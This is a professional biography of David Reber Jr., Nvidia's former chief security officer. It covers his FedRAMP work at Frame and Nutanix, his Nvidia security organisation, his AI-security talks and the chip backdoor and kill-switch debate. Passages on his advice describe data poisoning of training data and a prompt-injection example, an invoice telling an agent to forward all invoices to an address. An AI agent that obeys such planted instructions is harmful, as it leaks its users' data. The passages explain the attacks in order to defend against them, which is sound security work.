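# Professional biography of David Reber Jr., former chief security officer of Nvidia

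## Education, government service and work at Frame and Nutanix

David Reber Jr. is a computer security executive who led security at Nvidia, which makes most of the advanced chips that AI systems run on. He left Nvidia in August 2026 after seven years there, four of them as chief security officer, according to Begeek's *Nvidia* (2026). Before joining Nvidia, he worked for the US government for more than a decade, then held security posts at two software companies, Frame and Nutanix, which bought Frame.

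A chief security officer is the executive responsible for protecting a company's systems, data and people. The officer decides which risks to spend money on reducing first and runs the teams that look for intruders. At Nvidia, the job also extended to the company's customers. CXOTalk's *David Reber, NVIDIA*, a biography on the site of an executive interview series, also lists Reber as head of product security.

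Product security means making what a company sells hard to attack. It differs from protecting the company's own offices and networks mainly because customers have to install the fixes. If an attacker steals an employee's password, the company can cancel it the same afternoon. But when customers already have a flawed product, the maker can only write a fix, warn them and hope they install it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)*, dated 26 August 2026, is a typical warning. It lists vulnerabilities in several Nvidia products, including older software versions for the DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer, and encourages users to apply the updates. Much of the work comes earlier, at the design stage. NVIDIA's *Daniel Rohrer*, the biography of a vice president in this field, mentions platform security, the protection of AI models and agents, and confidential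 computing, which uses hardware to protect data even while a chip is processing it.

### Degree and government career

Reber earned a bachelor's degree in Information Sciences and Technology from the Pennsylvania State University, according to CXOTalk. CXOTalk does not give the year, and *David Reber Jr*, his author page on NVIDIA's blog, does not mention his education.

The same two biographies are the main evidence for Reber's government career. Nvidia credits Reber with more than ten years of information technology and security leadership for the US government. CXOTalk says Reber served for over a decade as a senior staff officer in the US Intelligence Community, the federal organisations that gather and analyse intelligence. The descriptions are compatible, since intelligence organisations need people to run and protect their computers, but Nvidia's wording suggests a manager of systems,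 while CXOTalk's leaves room for work closer to intelligence operations.

Neither biography names an agency, and "senior staff officer" is too general a title to identify one. Press coverage adds little. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) describes Reber only as a former US government cybersecurity official. Companies and interview hosts tend to get such biographies from the person they describe, so the agreement on "more than ten years" is probably not independent confirmation.

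CXOTalk lists the fields in which Reber has worked, and some of them sound like government work. "Advanced cyber operations" usually means getting into an adversary's networks or keeping the adversary out of one's own. Offensive security research looks for ways to break into systems, whether to use the weaknesses or to fix them. "Secure mobile tactical communications" suggests equipment that people carry in the field and that an enemy must not be able to overhear. The list also includes insider threat (the danger from people who already have legitimate access), global enterprise security and the design of secure cloud services. Because the list covers Reber's whole background and CXOTalk does not assign the items to particular jobs, the cloud work could just as well belong to the years at Frame and Nutanix.

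No source gives a start or end date for Reber's government service. He was almost certainly working at Frame by December 2017. If his government service was continuous and came first, subtracting its length from that date gives an estimated start of 2007 or earlier.

### Frame

Frame, a company in San Mateo, California, let people use Windows programs without installing them. The program ran on a server in a large cloud provider's data centre, and the user viewed and controlled it through an ordinary web browser. This is called virtual desktop infrastructure, or VDI. Nutanix, which later owned the product, advertised that it also ran Linux programs and worked in all the common browsers. The product appealed partly for convenience, because a cheap laptop could now operate a demanding engineering program, and partly for security, because the files stayed in the data centre rather than on a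 laptop that could be lost.

Frame (2017) named Adobe, Autodesk and Siemens among the companies using its service and put its total funding since 2013 at $32 million. Its backers included Microsoft's venture arm and In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that looks for technology useful to US intelligence agencies. In August 2017 the company announced that Jason Holloway would lead its Washington office and public-sector business. Holloway came from the federal government and, by Frame's account, had led a $600 million contract to bring Amazon's cloud services to the intelligence community. Reber made a similar move to Frame, but no source connects the two hirings or shows that he and Holloway had worked together before.

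Government customers needed more assurance than a design studio would. With a service like Frame's, officials open government documents on Amazon's or Microsoft's computers through a start-up's software, and a single weakness in that software could expose many documents at once. Frame responded in part by offering the service in clouds set up for government use, such as Microsoft's Azure Government and Amazon's GovCloud, which keep official work apart from that of ordinary commercial customers. This addressed where the data was stored, but an agency would still want an outside assessment of whether Frame's own software was secure.

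Reber was director of security and solutions at Frame, according to NVIDIA. "Solutions" at a software company usually means fitting the product to a particular customer's needs, so the title suggests that his job included both protecting the service and explaining it to buyers.

*VDI with Frame on Azure Government* (Michelotti, 2017), a post dated 14 December 2017, introduced an episode of Microsoft's Azure Government video series in which "Dave Reber from Frame" talked to the host, Steve Downs. Reber described some of Frame's history and a few of the ways customers used it. The episode also covered Frame's browser-based tools for administrators and its "secure browser".

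The secure browser was a second browser, running inside Frame. Nutanix's *Web Browsers Your Greatest Strength and Weakness* explains the idea in a later version of the product. Each user gets a separate, isolated browser in the cloud, and the service erases every change made to it when the session ends. If a malicious web page infects that browser, the infection stays on a temporary machine in a data centre and disappears with it, so the official's own laptop is much less exposed. Administrators also have one configuration to maintain instead of what might have been dozens. The arrangement does not protect a user who types a password into a fraudulent page.

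Reber also played high-definition video over a remote session with a delay of more than two seconds, which would make most remote desktops miserable to use. Video is a fairly easy test, however, because the data mostly flows in one direction and the viewer does not have to do anything. Someone editing a spreadsheet over the same connection would still have waited about two seconds to see each change.

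Michelotti gives no job title or biography, so identifying this person as the same Reber is an inference, though a strong one. The name and company both match NVIDIA's account of Reber's career, and a director of security and solutions is a natural choice to present a product to government buyers. The video is also the only dated evidence that places Reber at Frame, but it does not show when the job began or ended.

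### Nutanix and FedRAMP

Nutanix, a publicly traded company that sells software for running data centres and clouds, bought Frame within the following year or so. Frame was still announcing its own executives in August 2017, and by 25 September 2018 Nutanix (2018) described it as "recently acquired". Reber then took a post at Nutanix.

The two biographies also word that post differently. NVIDIA's lists Reber as senior director of cybersecurity at Nutanix, while CXOTalk's lists him as senior director of security for Nutanix Frame and Government Cloud Services. The rank is the same, but the first title could easily suggest that he ran cybersecurity for all of Nutanix, while the second limits the job to one product and the services built for government. The longer title is probably closer to the real one, since people shorten titles for a brief biography more often than they lengthen them. It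 also fits Nutanix's effort at the time to get Frame through FedRAMP.

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is the US government programme that assesses and authorises cloud services for federal agencies. Conrad, then the programme's acting director, explained in *FedRAMP Updates* (2023) that federal policy requires a risk-based authorisation for every government system. IT Brew's *Eyeing supply chains, FedRAMP keeps government services in the cloud* (2022) reports that each agency had its own way of approving services until FedRAMP began in 2011. A company might have had to prove the same things to every agency it served. FedRAMP set common requirements, drawing on those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and lets agencies reuse an assessment once a service has passed it. Passing comes close to giving a company permission to sell to the whole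 government, which is why companies put up with the effort.

Frame went through FedRAMP in three public steps. In September 2018 Nutanix announced that Frame for Government, a version of the service that ran only in US government clouds, was FedRAMP Ready. The in-depth assessment was still to come, and Nutanix described the designation only as bringing Frame closer to authorisation.

The second step came almost a year later. Hoffman (2019) reported on 29 August 2019 that Nutanix had received the "in process" designation, one step short of authorisation at the moderate level. By then, Nutanix had renamed the desktop service Xi Frame and combined it with Xi Beam, a tool for tracking an organisation's cloud spending, under the name Xi Government Cloud.

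On 6 May 2020, a date taken from the press release's web address, Nutanix announced that Xi Government Cloud was FedRAMP Authorized at the moderate level. The service had completed a full security assessment against 325 controls, which are required safeguards such as a procedure for closing an employee's account when that person leaves. It had taken a little over nineteen months to move from Ready to Authorized. The timing was good for Nutanix, which pitched the service to agencies whose staff had suddenly begun to work from home.

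Nutanix had advertised Frame for Government in 2018 as suitable for "some of the most sensitive US government workloads", which overstated what a moderate authorisation allows. Nutanix later said that the moderate controls correspond to the Defense Department's Impact Level 2, which is the department's lowest level for cloud services and is meant for public and other less critical information. The authorisation covered much everyday office work but not classified material.

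FedRAMP has since changed its labels and now offers "certifications" in classes. It says a company that already holds a common commercial security report can get the least demanding one in under two months. That class requires far less than the moderate assessment did, so the two periods are not directly comparable.

The date of Reber's move to Nvidia is an estimate, so it is unclear how much of this happened while Reber was at Nutanix. Counting back seven years from August 2026 puts the move at about August 2019. By that estimate, the Ready designation of September 2018 came during Reber's time at Frame and Nutanix. The In Process designation came in the same month as the estimated move, and "seven years" may be rounded, so it could have come before or after Reber left. The authorisation of May 2020 very probably came after Reber left, because joining Nvidia later than that would mean barely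 six years there.

Reber's personal part in it is harder to establish. Nutanix's 2018 and 2020 announcements do not mention him, and neither does Hoffman. Holloway, who had moved to Nutanix with Frame, and Chris Howard, who ran public-sector sales, speak for the company. Reber's absence does not mean much, since press releases normally quote people who deal with customers rather than those who prepare evidence for assessors. A senior director of security for government cloud services would ordinarily have done much of that preparation, and the 2020 assessment must have rested partly on work from the year before. Reber therefore probably had a substantial role, but no source credits him with any of the three designations.

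## Posts and responsibilities at Nvidia, 2019 to 2026

Reber joined Nvidia in about 2019 and became chief security officer in about 2022. Both years are estimates, counted back from Reber's departure using Begeek's figures of seven years at the company and four as chief security officer. Those figures are probably rounded, so either date could be half a year out. Technopolis News' *Chefe de segurança da Nvidia saiu meses antes da saída de Huang* (2026) gives the same figures, but the two articles appeared a day apart and share so many details that they probably summarise the same original, so they are better treated as one source.

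Reber probably didn't start at Nvidia much before 2019, since that would leave little time for his job at Nutanix. He had been promoted by 2023, when CXOTalk interviewed him as chief security officer and head of product security in *Cybersecurity Strategy and AI in 2023*.

No source names Reber's first post at Nvidia or describes the roughly three years before his promotion. His double title in 2023 might mean that he ran product security first and kept that role when he was promoted, but he could just as well have received both titles at once.

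### Rank and reporting line

Board Cybersecurity's *NVIDIA CORP 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2024) and *NVIDIA CORP 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026) reproduce the cybersecurity sections of the 10-Ks, or annual reports, that Nvidia filed with the US securities regulator on 21 February 2024 and 25 February 2026. Nvidia filed both during Reber's four years as chief security officer, but neither names the holder of that post.

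Nvidia's filings put the officer's experience in government and private companies at over 17 years in 2024 and over 18 years in 2026. The figure rose by only one year over that period, apparently because Nvidia did not update it carefully, but both statements are true of a career that began before February 2007. This agrees with the estimate that Reber entered government service in 2007 or earlier.

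In both years the chief security officer reported to the senior vice president of software engineering, so at least one executive stood between Reber and the chief executive. This arrangement has an advantage for product security, because the people who must fix flawed code work for the same boss as the person asking them to fix it. Its disadvantage is that if a security problem threatens to delay a software release, the executive who settles the dispute also wants the release to go out.

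As chief security officer, Reber reported to the board of directors once a year with members of the security team. They also gave regular updates to the board's Audit Committee, which reviews the company's controls on information security. A leadership team of executives from different departments also met regularly to review cybersecurity. During some attacks, these executives worked with the incident response team and helped direct the company's response.

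The work also covered Nvidia's suppliers, because the company's confidential information could be stolen from them. Nvidia sent suppliers security questionnaires and routinely checked the riskiest ones against industry standards such as ISO 27001, which covers information security management. By 2026, Nvidia had added to the filing that the checks depended on how sensitive the supplier and its data were.

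### How Reber organised the work

Reber explained the job to CXOTalk's host, Michael Krigsman, by comparing it with earlier ones. A cloud company mainly has to protect the services it runs, and a software company mainly has to deliver its programs securely. Nvidia had to do both and develop hardware too, including "bring-up", when engineers first get a new chip working.

A cloud service is the easiest of these to repair, because the company controls the servers and doesn't have to wait for customers to install a fix. A mistake in a chip's circuits may be impossible to remove after manufacture, so engineers need to find it much earlier. Reber emphasized the tools used to build and run the products. Nvidia's teams used many different ones, and no single security product would have suited all the developers.

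He therefore divided the specialists between a central organisation and the product teams. The central group provided common tools for scanning code for mistakes, detecting malicious software, and recording and monitoring activity. Other security architects and engineers worked inside the business units, where they helped developers with their code or made sure chips had the security features they needed. Nvidia called the whole group its "virtual security team", and part of its purpose was to share lessons between business units.

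The specialists in the product teams reported directly to engineering managers. Reber presented this as a way to have someone within each team who could help. He did not discuss the drawback that a specialist may find it hard to object to a launch wanted by the manager who writes their performance review. The central group offers some protection, since its tools can find a problem whether or not anyone in the product team wants to raise it.

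Two of Nvidia's employee profiles, both by Hirai, illustrate the jobs involved. *From Intern to Innovator* describes Neha Hudait, who joined in 2022 as a technical security product manager after two internships. Hudait's team develops products that protect Nvidia's staff in their daily work, which sounds much like the central tools that Reber described. *Meet an NVIDIA Cloud Security Architect Keeping AI Safe* describes Laura Seletos, a principal cloud security architect who became interested in the field when a university class had students try to break into their own school's systems. The profiles are partly recruitment material, so they are better evidence of what jobs existed than of how well the organisation worked.

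Reber wanted the security team to treat Nvidia's developers as customers who could go elsewhere, as they often can in practice. Employees who find the official tools too slow may quietly use unapproved ones, known in the industry as shadow IT, which leaves the security team with systems to protect that it doesn't know about. Reber's answer was to make the common tools easy to connect and well documented. He also wanted security staff who had worked as developers or could at least write code, so that they could help make the changes they demanded.

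Reber applied the same thinking to unusual requests. He thought the team could always agree to some part of what a developer proposed, let the developer take a limited first step, and learn from it before allowing the next. Once a technology had stabilized, the team would supply ready-made configurations that other developers could copy without repeating the discussion. This approach works best when the first step is easy to reverse, and is harder to apply to a chip that is about to go into production.

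Inside the company, Reber assumed that an attacker would get in at some point, so the team tried to detect intruders quickly and limit what they could reach. If a developer's account opens only the files that developer needs, an intruder who takes over the account has to try other systems to get anything more, and those attempts make the intruder easier to notice. Reber also said he had interviewed employees whose mistakes had let an attacker in, and that they felt very bad about it. He wanted safeguards that made such mistakes less likely.

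Software companies usually separate the machines on which developers experiment from those that serve customers, but AI development made this harder. Reber pointed out that once a company puts a model to use, the experimental area where data scientists trained it has in effect become part of the live product and needs the same protection. The data sets could also run to petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), more than ordinary security tools could process.

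His team also helped with Nvidia's AI governance, though it did not judge the ethics of particular models. The security team worked with specialists in ethics and law to determine what Nvidia needed to know about a model's data, such as who had supplied it. It then designed systems to track the data and put requirements into suppliers' contracts.

### Security "of" and "in" the product

Reber divided product security into security "of" the product and security "in" the product. Security of the product is the work Nvidia does behind the scenes, which for a cloud service includes removing bugs from the code and watching the servers for intruders. Security in the product consists of features that customers use to protect themselves, such as a log of how their own people use the service.

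The customer needs that log because Nvidia cannot tell who ought to be using a customer's account. If someone logs in to a hospital's Nvidia account at three in the morning, Nvidia may be able to see the login, but only the hospital knows whether the person is a doctor on the night shift. Reber said that Nvidia therefore had to be clear about which protections it provided and which were up to the customer. Otherwise, each could easily assume that the other was watching the account.

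Nvidia used its own products, and Reber said the security team was always their first customer. The team had to secure its own use of a product with the same features other customers would get, so it had a good chance of noticing if one was missing.

Reber's teams aimed to be involved in each product from the time Nvidia defined it. They asked who the first customer would be, what regulations that customer had to follow and what features would protect its work. The answers went into the product's definition. They stayed involved through design, development and operation until Nvidia retired the product and stopped supporting it. In the later stages, much of their work was telling customers about vulnerabilities and supplying updates.

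This is Reber's own account of how the organisation was supposed to work, and he had good reason to describe it favourably. He gave no figures for the team's size, the number of flaws it found or how often security problems delayed products. The interview is good evidence of his responsibilities and intentions, but not of how consistently Nvidia's product teams followed the plan.

### Other senior security posts

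Daniel Rohrer also holds a senior security post at Nvidia, as vice president of product security architecture and research, according to the company. He began there as an intern more than 27 years ago, worked on the software that runs Nvidia's GPUs (the chips on which most AI systems run) and sits on the company's AI ethics review committee. His title covers product security research and architecture, which means deciding how a product's protections should fit together before engineers build them. Reber was responsible for product security as a whole and for protecting the company itself.

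Mark Weatherford's post has more to do with governments. CISAC's *Mark Weatherford* lists Weatherford as head of cybersecurity policy and strategy and describes work on public policy, regulation and federal agencies' use of Nvidia's technology. Weatherford was previously vice president of AI policy and standards at Gretel. Weatherford would naturally handle a new cybersecurity law, while the chief security officer would have to make sure that Nvidia's systems complied with it.

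These titles do not show whether Rohrer or Weatherford reported to Reber. Both biographies describe current posts, so the work may have been divided differently earlier in Reber's time at the company.

### Departure and successor

Reber announced his departure on LinkedIn in August 2026. According to Begeek, he wrote that he had not planned the change and that family and health had to come first. Begeek saw no reason to dispute this explanation. Technopolis News asked what Nvidia's security team had known about the US investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China, but reported no public evidence connecting the staff changes to that case. Megaspeed denies the allegation.

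Saša Zdjelar succeeded Reber, who had come to Nvidia from government and cloud software. Zdjelar had spent 17 years at the oil company ExxonMobil in Houston, a year at the software company Salesforce and several years at the cybersecurity company ReversingLabs. Neither outlet gives Reber's last working day or Zdjelar's first, and neither man answered questions about the handover.

### The change of November 2026

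On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that its chief security officer would report directly to the chief executive. The change was part of a larger expansion of the company's work on national security and export controls, the rules that limit which chips it may sell abroad. NVIDIA announced separately that its board had already set up a committee to oversee these subjects.

The chief security officer's post already existed when NVIDIA listed it among three "new compliance and security senior leadership roles"; the two annual filings show that it existed by February 2024. The company said that it had created the post of chief compliance officer, for which it was considering outside candidates, and that it had a new vice president for global intelligence and national security. About the chief security officer it announced only the reporting line. *Nvidia Tightens Security Ahead of Jensen Huang's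 Hearings* (Yildirim, 2026) also treats the officer as someone Nvidia already had.

The change therefore meant that an existing post no longer reported to the senior vice president of software engineering. According to Yildirim, the new vice president also reports to the chief executive and has a team that will assess the national security risks of Nvidia's products, services and customers, so Nvidia's security work is not all under one person. Reber worked under the older arrangement until at least February 2026, and Zdjelar was in the post by the time Nvidia made the change.

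## Talks, interviews and articles on AI and hardware security

Reber's dated public statements run from February 2023 to August 2025, while he was chief security officer, except for a 2017 Azure Government video. Most are about protecting AI systems or using AI to protect other systems. The last, about hidden controls in chips, brought him into a political dispute that was still going on when he left Nvidia.

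### From protecting networks to protecting data

CXOTalk released its interview with Reber on 8 February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Krigsman asked how AI had changed Reber's thinking. Reber said that ten or more years earlier, companies had mostly guarded the edge of their networks and trusted whoever was inside. They later began to protect each application separately, so that an intruder who got past the edge could not move freely. Reber traced the term "zero trust" to this period. It means checking every request, even one from inside the network. He said AI was now pushing companies to protect the data itself, wherever it went.

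An AI system's data often moves between many places. A retailer might collect video in its shops, store it in a regional data centre and train a model on it in a rented cloud. No single security perimeter covers all of these places, and a stranger could open a camera in a shop. Reber therefore wanted to protect data while it was being stored, moved and processed.

Encryption protects stored data and data in transit fairly well. It does less for data in use, because a processor normally has to decrypt data before working on it, and anyone who controls the server may then be able to read it. Confidential computing keeps the data in a hardware-protected area that other programs on the machine, including the cloud company's own, cannot read. Before sending any data, the customer can request an attestation, a signed report from the hardware on what it is running, and send nothing if the report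 looks wrong. Confidential computing does not stop the customer's own program from leaking the data.

Reber also spoke of an attack's "blast radius", meaning how much the attacker can reach after getting in. The narrow account permissions he wanted for Nvidia's developers were a way to limit it. He told CXOTalk that most major breaches start simply, when someone clicks the wrong link or approves a login request they should have refused. He also repeated the common complaint in the field that an attacker has to succeed only once, while defenders have to stop every attempt. His own approach makes this less true, since an intruder in a well-divided network has to keep succeeding after getting in.

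The same concern led him to say that training environments become part of production, because a model carries the effects of its training data. For example, an attacker who slips mislabelled pictures into the data for a model that inspects car parts may cause it to pass faulty parts, without ever touching the factory's computers. Reber mentioned this type of attack, called data poisoning, as one of the new threats that security teams had to watch for.

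He advised other companies to trace their training data, as Nvidia did, in much the same way that software teams already track changes to code. Nvidia would tell customers where the data came from and let them decide whether the risk was acceptable. A good record makes tampering easier to find, but it cannot show that the data was correct to begin with.

When Krigsman asked about transparency, Reber said, "It's AI until you trust it. Then it's automation." People tend to call a system AI while they still feel they should check its work, and stop calling it that once it is reliable and dull, as with spam filters. But trust can also come from habit, and people who have stopped checking a system may not notice when it starts to fail. Reber proposed telling users how a model had been trained and continuing to test it. Krigsman then complained that an automated system had locked him out of an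 important account and left him no person to appeal to. Reber agreed that such systems needed a human in the loop and said they should explain their decisions quickly.

Reber used almost the same line about trust in an interview with VentureBeat, probably from early 2023, since its introduction refers to ChatGPT's launch "back in November". He compared the defender's AI to a self-driving car, which has to get its passenger to the destination, and the attacker's situation to a demolition derby, where any impact counts as a win. By this reasoning, defenders need much more reliable AI than attackers do. He expected ChatGPT to help unskilled people tailor attacks to many targets at once. Among other things, he suggested wasting attackers' time with honeypots, decoy systems made to look valuable, and giving the decoys enough AI to respond to an intruder.

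Reber was more hopeful about defenders in *Cybersecurity, AI and Data Science*, a Techstrong TV video interview dated 2 March 2023. He explained why security teams would find it easier to benefit from AI as data science developed.

### Advice to companies

Reber wrote four articles for Nvidia's blog, and the first three mainly advise other companies. "Six Steps Toward AI Security" probably appeared in 2023, since it opens by referring to the aftermath of ChatGPT and his November 2023 article mentions it as an earlier post. Its main advice, which OODA Loop quotes, is that companies should extend their existing security instead of starting afresh. It advises them to widen their threat analysis and their ways of responding, secure the data supply chain, use AI to get more done, be transparent and keep improving.

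Reber gave the example of an attacker who changes a model's behaviour by accessing the data while the model trains on a cloud service. A company's existing red team, the specialists who attack its systems to find weaknesses, could look for this problem. Reber wrote that the team would need access to the AI systems and data, and a good working relationship with the data scientists.

NVIDIA published *Three Ways Generative AI Can Bolster Cybersecurity* on 16 November 2023, according to the news feed of Cyber Tzar (2023). In it, Reber turned to using AI for defence. He recommended giving developers an assistant that helps them write secure code, using a language model to decide which software flaws to fix first, and generating artificial examples of attacks to train other models.

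The second recommendation addressed a problem he had described to CXOTalk. A company may be missing hundreds of patches, and its staff need to know which three flaws an attacker is most likely to exploit in their network. Nvidia built a trial system for this, and Reber reported that it made human analysts up to four times faster.

His example for the third was spear phishing, in which an attacker writes a fraudulent email for a particular victim. Companies rarely share details of successful attacks, so defenders have few real examples to study. Nvidia generated artificial emails, trained a model on them and found that it caught 21% more spear-phishing emails than existing tools. Reber did not name those tools or say how many genuine emails the model wrongly flagged, which matters because a filter can always catch more fraud by blocking more email overall.

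In March 2024 Reber spoke at GTC, Nvidia's conference on AI and accelerated computing. Liu, in *A Mighty Meeting*, a post for that year's RSA security conference, reports that Reber encouraged security specialists to start with low-risk uses of AI. Reber also made five suggestions for protecting machine learning. Some repeated the "Six Steps", such as securing data supply chains and updating plans for responding to attacks. He was more specific about transparency, recommending model cards and data cards, which describe how a model or data set was made, and software bills of materials, which list a program's components. If researchers find a flaw in a widely used component, a company with such a list can quickly check whether it is affected. He also suggested developing security tests for models and data sets and joining community events such as security hackathons.

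Reber gave a fuller example from inside Nvidia in "Security in the Age of AI", a talk at the NVIDIA AI Summit of 7 to 9 October 2024. Nvidia had found that a general AI model struggled with the company's huge store of data, particularly when it had to follow limits on who could see what. According to MeriTalk, Reber's team split the work among "expert agents" for areas such as sales, human resources and finance. A central system routed each employee's question by topic to the right agent, which operated under strict access controls.

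This design applies the idea of a small blast radius to a chatbot, so someone who manipulates the sales agent can't get salary records from it. It relies on ordinary access controls instead of a model to protect confidential data, which is probably the most useful part of the talk for other companies. The central system still has to route each question correctly, and a question that needs both sales and salary data would be harder to handle safely.

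Reber told the audience to start using AI immediately because anyone who waited for perfection would already be behind. He also warned that employees could now harm themselves by accident. A harmless-looking browser plugin might run hidden scripts and send out sensitive data, and people would have to learn which questions not to ask an AI assistant.

MeriTalk reported that Nvidia's new design for a security agent could cut the time needed to analyze software vulnerabilities from days to seconds, a larger gain than the fourfold one the 2023 article had claimed for human analysts. The two figures probably measure different things. Even if an agent can gather the facts in seconds, a person may still need hours to check them and install the patch without breaking anything.

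Reber discussed AI agents at greater length in *How Agentic AI Enables the Next Leap in Cybersecurity*, an article Cyber Tzar dates to 28 April 2025. An agent can use tools and take actions, so its mistakes can do more damage than a chatbot's wrong answer. Reber recommended testing agents before release, restricting them while they ran and protecting the machines they ran on.

He recommended testing tools including Garak, which automatically attacks a language model to find its weaknesses. For example, it can try prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. An agent that sorts invoices might open one containing the words "forward all invoices to this address" and follow that instruction. Testing can find some of these weaknesses before release. Guardrails, which are rules on what the agent may say or do, can then block some of the remaining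 attacks.

Reber recommended running a server's security controls on a separate processor, Nvidia's BlueField, instead of on its main one. That way, an intruder who takes over the main processor does not automatically control the software meant to detect intruders. He also recommended confidential computing, which Nvidia had extended from a single GPU to groups of up to eight. Large models often need several GPUs, so protecting only one would have been of limited use.

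The article is partly a product catalogue, as Reber names an Nvidia tool for nearly every need he describes. His general advice, to test agents and limit their access, applies equally well to companies that use other tools.

### The statement on backdoors and kill switches

In his best-known article, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (5 August 2025), Reber opposed both backdoors and kill switches. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal access controls. A kill switch is a built-in control that lets someone disable a chip remotely. Either can exist without the other. A spy could use a backdoor to copy data from a chip that keeps working normally, and a government could require a kill switch that every buyer knew about.

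Reber was responding to suspicions in China and proposals in the United States, though he named neither country's officials. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. Reber acknowledged only that some people suspected such controls might already exist. Nvidia also published the article in Chinese, evidently to reassure customers there too.

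US lawmakers wanted to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. Tech.co's *New Bipartisan Bill Takes Aim at Nvidia Chip Smuggling* reported that Democratic Representative Bill Foster planned a bill to track chips and verify their location. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsors, in May 2025. Its backers thought it might also benefit chipmakers. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*, dated 15 July 2025, suggests that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries.

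Reber mainly argued that a hidden control creates a single point of failure. Security engineers normally use several layers of protection, so that an attacker who defeats one still faces the others. A kill switch has to work despite those layers, so anyone who steals the secret that operates it, or finds a flaw in it, could disable chips that were otherwise well protected. Reber pointed out that the uses of Nvidia's GPUs include medical scanners and air-traffic radar, so the damage could spread far beyond AI companies. If the flaw were in the circuits, Nvidia might be unable to repair the chips it had already sold.

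His historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but let the government read them using reserve copies of the keys. Reber wrote that researchers found fundamental flaws in it and that the government's access undermined users' confidence.

The Clipper comparison supports his point about trust better than his point about hackers. The chip's best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze found in 1994, let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access, but it did not let strangers read everyone's messages. Clipper was also meant for reading communications, while a kill switch stops a machine from working. Clipper does show that a government can build a control into a chip and still fail to get the access it wanted.

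Reber then answered the objection that people already accept phones that their owners can remotely locate or erase after a theft. He wrote that these are optional software features under the user's control, and that Nvidia supported similar software for monitoring and repairing its GPUs with the customer's consent. He compared a kill switch in a chip to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The comparison is fair for an honest buyer but has less force against smugglers, who will switch off any optional feature that might reveal them.

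The claim that Nvidia's chips do not already contain backdoors comes from the company itself. Reber called for independent validation of products in general, but cited no outside examination of the H20. Outsiders would find the claim hard to check, because such a chip has tens of billions of transistors and Nvidia does not publish its full design. The company also had a strong commercial reason to reassure Chinese buyers. But a secret backdoor would be very risky for Nvidia, because its discovery could ruin sales far beyond China.

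### The reply from supporters of the US bill

The main reply to Reber is that a chip's location can be checked without giving anyone the power to turn it off. A text of the bill dated 29 August 2025, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), calls for a mechanism "that permits location verification". A supporter writing in the Washington Examiner stresses that physical checks, as well as software, would count.

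The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 also allows several methods. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the bill's definition, which includes regular audits at the buyer's approved site. Location pings are another option, and the Commerce Department would choose which to use. For example, a server in a known place could send the chip a message and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds would show that the chip was within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

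This reply works well against the charge that the bill demands kill switches, because an audit adds nothing to the chip and a ping can report the chip's location without being able to stop it. Reber's point about consent is harder to dismiss, because a compulsory ping would not be optional or under the user's control. Audits avoid that problem but may catch fewer smugglers. Rehman points out that the bill asks for "periodic" inspections, not surprise ones, so a dishonest buyer could have time to move the evidence.

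Nvidia has since become more open to location checks, at least technically. In December 2025 it announced it had developed technology that could meet some of the bill's requirements, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, continued to oppose the bill and in March 2026 called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible".

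Foster said in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do what the bill asked, though they never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review, adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster's account is right, it weakens the industry's case that the checks may not work, but it does not contradict Reber, who had argued that hidden controls were dangerous, not that Nvidia could not build them.

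The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported. By July, senators were expected to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on Senator Banks's website. Negotiators were still considering it on 18 November 2026, when Rehman expected the defence bill's final text in December. The defence bill almost always passes, but negotiators can still remove or change the chip provisions. If the committee's version became law, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to start requiring the checks on exported chips.
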